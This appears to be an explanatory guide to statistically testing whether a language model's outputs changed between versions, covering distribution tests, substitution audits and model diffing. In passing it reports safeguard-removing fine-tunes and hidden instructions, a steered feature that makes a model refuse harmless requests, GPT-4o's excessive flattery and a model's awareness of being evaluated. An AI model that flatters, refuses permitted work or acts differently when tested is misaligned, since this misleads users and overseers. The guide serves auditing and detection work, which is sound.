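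The two models do differ on other measurements from the same runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost matter when estimating how many attacks a criminal could afford. Testers should choose such a measure before they see the results, because if they try enough measures, they will eventually find one on which any two versions differ.

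Failure rates are more informative than success rates when scores are near the top of the scale. Astra's system card reports that resistance to attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of less than 4 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of this kind because recent models score near the maximum on them.

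A harder test is the more lasting solution, but it interrupts the series of comparisons. AISI plans to revise Zero Energy, partly because a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Scores on the revised test will be comparable with the old ones only if AISI also runs the earlier models on it.

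## Test whether the outputs come from the same distribution

Two versions with equal scores can produce very different outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that each solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming problems. When they failed, one wrote code that didn't work and the other wrote gibberish. Scoring answers only as right or wrong counts both failures the same, although a programmer would notice the difference at once.

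Testers send the same prompts to both versions, collect several responses to each prompt from each version, and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets of responses could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did, and the test either rejects this or fails to. Nobody has to grade the responses, so the method also works for tasks without a correct answer, such as drafting a letter.

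Testers can't estimate the probability of every response, because there are too many. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. So testers need a way to compare two distributions using a few hundred samples.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much more alike responses are within each version than between the two. For versions P and Q, its square is

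MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent responses from P, y and y′ are independent responses from Q, and E is an average over all possible responses. The kernel k is a function that measures how similar two responses are.

The simplest case is a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". Version P answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and version Q with probability 0.5. The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

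- Two answers from P match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two answers from Q match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- An answer from P matches one from Q with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. With this kernel it also equals the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.2² + 0.2². It would be zero if both versions gave "yes" equally often.

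Testers estimate the three averages from their samples, leaving out the comparison of any response with itself. The resulting discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, even if the versions are identical, so testers use a permutation test, much as they do for scores, to see how large a value chance could produce. For each prompt, they pool the responses from both versions, then repeatedly relabel them "old" and "new" at random and recalculate the discrepancy. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the real one, with the real one included in the count. If 5 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 6/1,000, or 0.006. The shuffles reuse responses the testers already have, so they add almost no expense. Rauba and colleagues warn that testers must shuffle the responses, not the similarity ratings, because ratings that involve the same response are related.

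Sample size matters as much here as it does for scores. If the answers split exactly as the probabilities predict, the results are:

| Answers per version | "Yes" from P and Q | Estimated MMD² | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 5 | −0.02 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 70 and 50 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

The true squared discrepancy can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can.

### Choosing what counts as similar

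The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If it gives 1 when two responses both pass or both fail an automatic check, the test compares only accuracy. If it gives 1 only when two responses are identical, the test can detect any difference given enough samples, but long responses almost never match exactly, so the number needed may be impractical.

Gao and colleagues chose a compromise based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. Their kernel instead counts the positions where two responses have the same token. For example, "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 10 mg" match on four words out of five. Partial similarities therefore contribute evidence even if no two responses are identical. But an extra word at the start of one response shifts every later word, so two almost identical responses may hardly match.

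Rauba and colleagues compare meanings instead. They use another model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same. They compare the resulting sets of similarity ratings with a measure other than MMD, but the shuffling works the same way. If this test finds no difference, the versions may still differ in wording, tone or anything else the ratings don't capture. It may therefore suit a hospital checking medical advice better than a publisher concerned about house style.

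### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues called the general problem Model Equality Testing and tried their Hamming test on known changes. They asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages. For each comparison, they collected an average of 10 responses per passage from each of the two models, with at most 50 tokens per response.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked copies (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text). It also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. Fine-tuning on computer code was detectable even in the Wikipedia passages, which suggests that the effects of fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject.

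The test detected the difference between Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of the time. It detected every difference between models from separate families, so a successor can be harder to distinguish from its predecessor than from a competitor's model. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a particular model to other people's software. The endpoints belonged to nine companies that were serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints produced output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit with a single set of prompts cost at most $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say that Together did not see the results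 before publication.

The test needs only text from both versions, so a hospital can use it on closed models, whose weights are secret, and can use stored responses if the provider has withdrawn the old version. However, a pass applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which studied unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, used the same method as a second check. It warns that passing doesn't certify that a service is supplying the genuine model, because the test covers only the samples collected.

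### The rank-based uniformity test

Testers who have the old version's weights can measure how unusual each new response would have been for the old version. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this with one response from the version under test for each prompt:

1. Generate 100 responses to the same prompt with the old version, called the reference model.
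2. Score all 101 responses. At each position, list the possible tokens from most to least probable according to the reference model, find the place of the token that appears in the response, and take the logarithm. The score is the average over the response. Places of 1, 1, 3 and 1 give (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.27.
3. Record the share of the 100 reference responses that scored lower, breaking ties at random. If 62 scored lower, the rank is 0.62.
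4. Repeat for all the prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the versions are the same, every rank is about equally likely. If the new version chooses words the old one would have found improbable, the ranks cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest rank. For large n, a value above about 0.46 is significant at the 5% level.

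Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the Hamming test by replacing a varying share of a model's responses, from none to all, with those of a modified copy and averaging each test's power over that range. For three models compressed to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the Hamming test 0.21 to 0.63. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit compression. Both detected hidden instructions designed to disable safeguards much more easily, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test. Both tests used 100 responses from the model under test, but the rank test spread them over 100 prompts, compared with 10 for the Hamming test, and drew on 10,000 local responses, which may explain part of its advantage.

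A rejection can be misleading. In one of their audits, the Hamming test rejected a hosted copy of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The hosting service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Testers should look at some of the raw text before they interpret any rejection.

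The rank test requires the models' weights, so it can be used only on open-weight models or by developers testing their own. A hospital that buys access to two closed versions can't use it.

### Word counts and other features

A less specialised approach is to measure simple features of each text and compare the two sets of measurements. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of word count, sentiment, variety of vocabulary and other features using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old version's responses have fewer than 100 words but only 45% of the new version's do, the statistic is at least 0.15. With 1,000 independent responses from each version, a statistic above about 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level.

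Dima and colleagues asked five old OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each. To measure how small a difference they could detect, they mixed texts from two successive models in different proportions and compared the mixtures. Word count was the most sensitive single feature. With 11,000 texts in each set, it distinguished 97% of the pairs of mixtures when their proportions differed by 3 percentage points, but none when they differed by 2.

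They also added a sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B that told the model to ignore the description that followed, which called it the "darkest and saddest" ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar sentence with "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. Individual reviews looked normal, so a person reading a handful would probably have missed both changes.

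Feature tests can be run without the model's weights and take little computing, and a shift in word count is easier to interpret than a discrepancy of 0.08. But they detect only changes in the chosen features. If a new version recommends a different drug in a sentence of the same length and tone, all of these measurements could stay the same. Testing many features also requires correcting for multiple tests.

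### When only a few responses come from another model

A provider might answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. This is much harder to detect than full substitution, because if a share ρ of the responses comes from the other model, the squared discrepancy is multiplied by ρ². With 10% substitution in the yes-or-no example, the probability of "yes" falls only from 70% to 68%, and the squared discrepancy is 0.0008, compared with 0.08 for full substitution. Detecting full substitution with 80% power takes about 90 answers per version, while detecting 10% substitution takes about 8,400.

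Honest providers make the problem harder because they choose their own temperatures and system prompts, and some penalize repeated words, often without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for such choices but still detects a small number of responses from another model.

The test begins with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability under the advertised model. Each response gets a standardised score:

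z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, H_t is the expected surprisal there, and σ_t² is its variance. A typical response from the advertised model scores near 0.

Suppose a model writes a 30-token response, always choosing between the same three tokens, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the tokens appear 20, 7 and 3 times, the response scores 0.1. If they appear 12, 9 and 9 times, it scores 4.0, because the rarest token appears more than three times as often as expected.

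A high score might only mean that an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the testers assumed. If the provider in the illustration ran the model at a temperature of 2 and the testers assumed 1, the average honest response would score about 2.1, and almost a quarter would score above 3. Mei and colleagues therefore try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects all responses equally. A few responses from another model barely change the chosen temperature. In one experiment, substituting 10% of the responses raised it from 0.50 to 0.57.

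The testers then count the responses that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, they run the advertised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, rules for excluding improbable tokens, penalties, system prompt and numerical precision. For each configuration, they simulate 2,000 honest audits and find the count that 95% of the audits don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts. In the main experiments, it was between 5 and 8 responses out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

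### False alarms and power in API-TAIL

Mei and colleagues evaluated the test on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, judging by the providers' documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. Of these, 17 served Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 9 served Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rates among them were:

| Model | Short responses, fixed settings | Longer responses, provider's default settings |
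|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.3% | 6.9% |

The 6.9% rate is above the 5% target for configurations in the calibration set but below the 10% limit the researchers set for real endpoints. Most endpoints had rates well under 1%. Leaving out the configurations that apply penalties raised the false-alarm rate on short responses from 3.5% to 26.9% for the Qwen developer's own endpoint.

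To measure power, the researchers replaced about 10% of the responses in simulated audits of 200 requests. The table gives the probability of detection when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Short responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
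| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different architecture | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The previous release was the hardest to detect, and detection depended heavily on who served it. For longer responses from the developer's platform, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. For the outside provider's copy, increasing the number of requests to 400 raised power from 0.69 to 0.93.

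Mei and colleagues calibrated the Hamming and rank tests on the same configurations and gave them 200 requests. Neither test had any power to detect 10% substitution by the previous release. The main comparison used only two responses per prompt for the Hamming test, but the test also detected nothing in a separate check on Qwen with ten. These were adapted versions of the tests, run by the developers of a competing method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

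Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.6 may still be easy to tell apart, because finding about 20 old responses among 200 is much harder than comparing 200 responses from one version with 200 from the other. API-TAIL may also have low power against a complete replacement, because its temperature adjustment removes shifts shared by the whole batch, and a new version may differ from the old one by such a shift. Testers comparing two whole versions should start with an ordinary two-sample test and keep API-TAIL for suspected mixtures.

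API-TAIL also needs the advertised model's weights to compute the scores, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. For models with published weights, an audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

### A detectable change may be harmless

With enough samples, all these tests, like those for scores, can detect differences that nobody cares about. Even a change in the prompt's punctuation may cause one. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first question and 94.8% to the second. They collected 168,700 answers to each, but about 210 would be enough to detect a gap that large with 80% power. (One description of the experiment also changes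 "great" to "a great man", so the full stops may not be responsible for the whole gap.)

Hardware can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 3B with itself on two types of Nvidia chip. The Hamming test rejected equality in 14% of trials, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Either the chips produced slightly different distributions or the test raised too many false alarms. Either way, a tester who relied on one rejection might have announced a new model when only the chip had changed.

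A rejection is therefore evidence of a change, but not evidence that the change is material. The size of the discrepancy doesn't establish materiality either. In the one-word example, the value is 0.08 whether the word is "Certainly" at the start of a letter or "yes" in answer to whether a patient needs an urgent scan. The first change is trivial, but the second would affect the care of one patient in five. In the study by Gao and colleagues, MMD values were also only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems, with one accounting for about 39% of the variation in the other.

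### A null hypothesis that includes legitimate configurations

One remedy is to use a composite null hypothesis, which is that the new responses match at least one of several configurations of the old version that the testers would accept. API-TAIL uses up to 19 configurations, but two can be enough. Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They ran a separate test for each precision and rejected the endpoint only if both p-values were below 0.01. An endpoint with p-values of 0.003 and 0.20 would pass, because its responses are compatible with one of the two.

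This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. If the endpoint uses 16-bit precision, the 16-bit test will reject it at most 1% of the time, and requiring a second rejection can't raise that rate. The rule also lowers power, because a real change has to produce two rejections to be detected.

Acharyya and colleagues apply the same idea to harmless rewordings of a question with a yes-or-no answer. They estimate the rate of "yes" for each rewording and measure the distance from the rate under test to the nearest of them:

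T = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

where p̂ⱼ is the estimated rate for rewording j and p̂′ is the rate under test. They reject only if T is larger than a threshold that depends on the number of rewordings and samples.

Testers could use the same statistic to compare versions. If the old version answers "yes" 66%, 70% and 73% of the time in three accepted configurations and the new version does so 75% of the time, the distance from the nearest old rate is 2 points. If the new rate were 50%, the distance would be 16 points. Adding configurations has a drawback here too, because with more estimates, one is more likely to land near the new rate by luck.

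The difficult part is deciding what belongs on the list. The API-TAIL calibration set included one default system prompt, but an endpoint that added a different system prompt still failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones. Those failures are false alarms only if the customer doesn't mind the extra instructions. A hospital that fixes its own prompt and temperature should include only the variation it can't control or doesn't care about, such as a change of chip or date format. If it also accepted every temperature between 0.5 and 1, a new version could become noticeably more erratic and still pass.

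### A minimum effect size

The other remedy is to allow a small difference. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the null hypothesis "no difference" with "a difference of at most ε", where the tester chooses ε. It also compares only one behaviour at a time. A scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1 for a trait such as toxicity, and the test compares the distributions of those ratings.

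The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts gives a number to the old version's rating and another to the new version's. The test then multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b_old) − φ(b_new)) / exp(ε)

where b_old and b_new are the two ratings and φ is the network's function. If the true difference is no larger than ε, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The testers can therefore check after every prompt and stop when it reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

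Dividing by exp(ε) makes the test ignore small changes. If φ differed by 0.10 on every prompt, the stake would reach 20 after 32 prompts with ε = 0 and after 67 with ε = 0.05. With a steady difference of 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the stake would shrink and the test would never reject. Real ratings fluctuate, so tests take longer in practice. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned several models to remove safeguards. With ε = 0 and at most 2,000 responses per trial, they detected even the least altered model in almost 80% of trials, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

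Choosing ε is harder than choosing a margin on a score, because a pharmacist can say how many extra dosage errors are tolerable, but nobody at the hospital can say how a distance of 0.05 between two distributions of ratings would affect patients. Testers can gauge the scale by measuring the distance between two configurations they already accept, and between the old version and one they have already rejected. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that one provider's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights, at 0.03, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

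As with scores, showing that the difference is smaller than ε requires an equivalence test. Failing to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same is not enough. For the hospital, it is more practical to use a distribution test as an alarm for unexpected changes and to judge materiality by its margins for dosage errors, omitted allergies and refusals. If the test detects a difference while all three measures stay within their margins, somebody should read the responses to find out what else has changed.

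## Find and describe differences nobody thought to test

A test of refusals can only find a change in refusals. A distribution test covers more, but its result is a number, so somebody still has to work out what changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give an example of what fixed tests miss. They used an editing technique to write ten facts into the weights of Llama 3 8B, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. On a standard personality test that scores only yes-or-no answers, the edited copy hardly differed from the original. In longer answers, it often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as politicians.

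Model diffing means looking for differences between two models without specifying them in advance, so it can suggest differences that nobody would have written a benchmark for. Testers can compare what the models write or, if they have the weights, what happens inside them. Either way, testers then have to confirm that the suggested differences are real.

### Asking a language model what changed

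The simplest method is to have another language model read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in six steps:

1. Give both versions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, have a language model list the differences between the two answers.
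3. Replace the versions' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fall into the same group, and group the differences by meaning.
4. Have a language model summarise each group in a sentence, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. Attribute the trait to the version that most of the group's differences point to, and discard the group if that version accounts for less than 65% of them.
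6. Check each proposal on 500 new prompts. An automated judge sees the proposal and both answers in random order. It picks the answer that fits better, or neither, without knowing which version the proposal refers to.

The new prompts guard against false alarms from testing many traits. Suppose a language model compares 20 pairs of answers on 100 traits, and the two versions don't actually differ on any of them. By chance, about four traits will still seem stronger in the same version's answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs.

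Pope and colleagues first sort the prompts by subject, then ask for one proposed difference per subject, based on about 20 pairs of answers. Their judge sees one answer at a time and rates, on a scale from 0 to 100, which version's described behaviour the answer matches. Proposing and checking one difference costs about 9 cents.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model internally represents each token it processes as a list of numbers, called activations. A model with 8 billion weights may use about 4,000 numbers per token at each stage of its calculation. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores many more concepts than there are numbers in the list and spreads each concept over many of them.

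A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild these lists from a large dictionary of patterns:

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the list of activations, d_i is the ith pattern in the dictionary and f_i is its strength. "Sparse" means almost all the strengths are zero for any given token. Each pattern is called a feature, and many have a recognisable subject, such as legal language or Markdown tables. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read the passages in which it is strongest.

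Kempf and colleagues also test a method based on these features. They feed each prompt and answer to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, for which a sparse autoencoder already exists. They then look for features that are active in more of one version's answers than the other's, and use a language model to describe the largest differences in sentences. The method also works on closed models because it requires only their text.

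### A comparison of the two methods

Kempf and colleagues judge a proposed difference by three criteria. The first is generalisation, or how well the proposal predicts behaviour on new prompts. They measure it with two numbers:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either version / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the predicted version / prompts where it picks either

The second criterion is interestingness, or how much the difference would matter to a practitioner if it were true. The third is abstraction level, which runs from 1 (a particular word or punctuation mark) to 5 (a general way of responding). Three language models rate each proposal on these two criteria, and the researchers average their ratings. The ratings are subjective and useful mainly for ranking proposals.

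Frequency and accuracy need to stay separate. Earlier work combined them as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Under that formula, a trait that appears in 10% of answers and always identifies the right version scores 0.1. A trait that the judge finds in every pair but that identifies the right version only 55% of the time gets the same score.

The researchers compared three pairs of models. In the first, they knew that one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the fine-tuned copy gave harmful advice. The text-based proposal was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the text-based method detected that the fine-tuned copy's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

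The second pair was Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this.

The third pair was closest to an ordinary update: the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found undocumented changes in style. These are two of the text-based proposals, with the percentages converted to prompts:

| The preview... | Frequency | Accuracy | Prompts for and against, of 500 |
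|---|---|---|---|
| uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 55 and 2 |
| uses clear headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 306 and 131 |

A direct count confirmed the first. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. LaTeX math notation also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the simple text-based method does about as well as the feature-based one and describes differences at a more useful level. For the tables, the text-based method proposed the description above, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The conclusion is weakest for the Gemini pair, where the text-based proposals averaged 63.4% accuracy and the feature-based ones 72.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two fine-tuned pairs, both averages were above 87%. The text-based method is still a sensible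 place to start because it needs no autoencoder, but testers should expect many weak proposals when an update is small.

### Crosscoders

Testers who have both models' weights can compare the activations directly. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength but two patterns, one for each model:

x_A ≈ Σ f_i d_i,A and x_B ≈ Σ f_i d_i,B

If a feature's pattern for model B is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to B and may be specific to A. Researchers measure this with a ratio:

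R_i = ‖d_i,A‖ / (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a pattern. The ratio is near 1 for a feature specific to A, near 0.5 for a shared one and near 0 for a feature specific to B.

A feature that appears specific to one model can be an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison between a base model and its chat version. The original kind of crosscoder, which uses an L1 penalty to keep features sparse, marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat version, but most of them were not. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which instead limits how many features can be active at once, largely avoided the problem.

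In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extend the method to models with different architectures. Such models may split text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be one token for one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other. The researchers match stretches of text between the models and use the activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

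They also change the crosscoder itself, because ordinary training favours shared features, which help to rebuild both models' activations. Their version reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and fixes the other model's patterns for those features at zero. In simulated data with known answers, it found more of the concepts that were truly specific to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

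### Checking a feature by changing behaviour

A feature's label is a guess about what the feature does. Jiralerspong and Bricken test the guess by steering the model. They add the feature's pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model writes, and see how the answers change.

They found these features, among others:

| Model | Other model in the comparison | Feature | Effect of strengthening it |
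|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Answers resemble propaganda |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | American exceptionalism | Answers assert American superiority |
| GPT-OSS 20B | A DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B | Refusal on copyright grounds | The model refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS 20B | The same DeepSeek model | ChatGPT identity | The model states that it is ChatGPT |

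Qwen normally declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Weakening the first feature made it give a more truthful answer. The feature's automatic label mentioned Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution, so a reader would hardly have expected propaganda. Across 30 prompts, steering strongly changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's.

Weakening the copyright feature stopped the refusals, but the model then usually invented text instead of reciting the book. The feature therefore controls refusals but not recall of the text.

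The researchers also gave features an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map to translate patterns from one model to the other, then had a language model judge whether the translated pattern had the same effect. All the features in the table received the maximum score of 5, but so did a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for the web software Django. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a difference matters. It means only that one model represents something in a way the other does not, and Llama may answer questions about Django just as well as Qwen.

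### Where crosscoders fail

Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The search narrowed as follows:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and with a reliable label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by a language model as important | 251 | 351 |

Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics, such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many had a close counterpart among the features flagged as exclusive to the other model, and both models refused similar requests. The models may process these topics differently, or the crosscoder may have failed to match equivalent features.

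The results also depended on training's random starting point. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time. The American exceptionalism feature and a feature for Taiwan each appeared twice, and one for the origins of COVID-19 appeared once, so a single run could have missed any of these three.

The method struggled in preliminary comparisons between a model and its own fine-tuned copy. This is its most serious limitation for many updates, since the new version is often a fine-tuned copy of the old one. Other crosscoders have worked better on such pairs, so the new method is most useful when a developer has changed the architecture.

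### How developers use diffing

Developers can compare internal activations before release, while outsiders usually have to rely on the text models produce. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in 2025 to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. That work compared stages of one model's training, not a finished model with its predecessor.

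They also suggest that diffing might have revealed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release. This is plausible, since flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, but nobody appears to have tested it. Developers have published little about using diffing to decide on a release, and Kempf and colleagues caution that the text-only methods they studied have not been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

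### How many proposals survive

Pope and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often a proposed difference fails on new prompts. They compared three modified models with their originals, using three sets of prompts. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B had undergone distillation, which here means training on another model's written reasoning. The second was the copy with ten edited facts. The third was a copy of Llama 2 7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed proposals over three runs:

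| Modification | Personality statements (135 proposals) | Text to complete, mostly about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Of the 200 proposals for each model, about 27% failed for the distilled model, 55% for the model with edited facts and 95% for the Harry Potter model. The language model that makes the proposals will produce a plausible sentence even when there is no difference to find, so an unchecked list of proposals about a small update may be mostly wrong.

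A failed proposal may still be true. The researchers measure a proposal's strength as the probability that the judge ranks a random answer from one version above a random answer from the other, in the direction the proposal predicts, so guessing gives 0.5. The weakest confirmed proposals scored roughly 0.57 to 0.62, so a real but smaller difference would probably have failed. The researchers correct for the number of proposals with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, at a 5% false discovery rate.

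Confirming a proposal also doesn't confirm each of its parts. One confirmed proposal about the distilled model mentions step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits, transparency, trust and context. If the reasoning alone were enough to tell the versions apart, the proposal would pass even if the rest were wrong. Testers should split such a proposal into separate claims and check each one.

### Biases in the proposals

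In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed the differences and judged them, and one of the three pairs also consisted of Gemini models. Using the same model for both steps makes a bias toward long answers harder to catch, because the model may mistake a wordier version for a more thorough one when proposing differences and then repeat the mistake when judging them. The versions would differ, but in length rather than thoroughness.

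The judge can also be inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one as assuming a female user. Testers can use a judge from another developer or, better, count the behaviour directly where possible, as with the tables and answer length.

Crosscoders don't need a language model to find features, but people or models still choose which ones to examine. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag features related to a list of concerns that included prejudice, censorship, deception and violence, so they would probably have missed a feature that made one model worse at arithmetic. They expected to find the political features because of earlier research, but the copyright feature surprised them.

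### When the search finds nothing

Finding no difference between two models is weak evidence that they are the same. For example, the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman did so when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers made the assumption, with no significant difference between the models. They then searched almost 20,000 prompts and found 513 that looked especially suitable, but the models still did not differ significantly. The testers therefore needed prompts aimed at that behaviour, because more prompts of the same general kind would have helped little.

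The Harry Potter model is a similar case. Testers who had used only the personality statements would have found no side effects. But when asked to complete texts about people, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong.

Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a new version does something dangerous in one answer out of 1,000, a search with 1,000 prompts will produce one example on average, which is too few to form a group. Testers should therefore draw prompts from the intended use, add some aimed at the worst plausible failures, and report which prompts they used.

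They can also plant a known difference, as with the score tests. Pope and colleagues added instructions that gave a model one of 36 personalities, and their method recovered the personality in every run. Those changes were strong and pervasive, so a fault planted in 2% of the hospital's summaries would be a fairer test. Comparing a model with itself would also show how many proposed differences pass the checks when no real difference exists.

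### Turning a description into a rate

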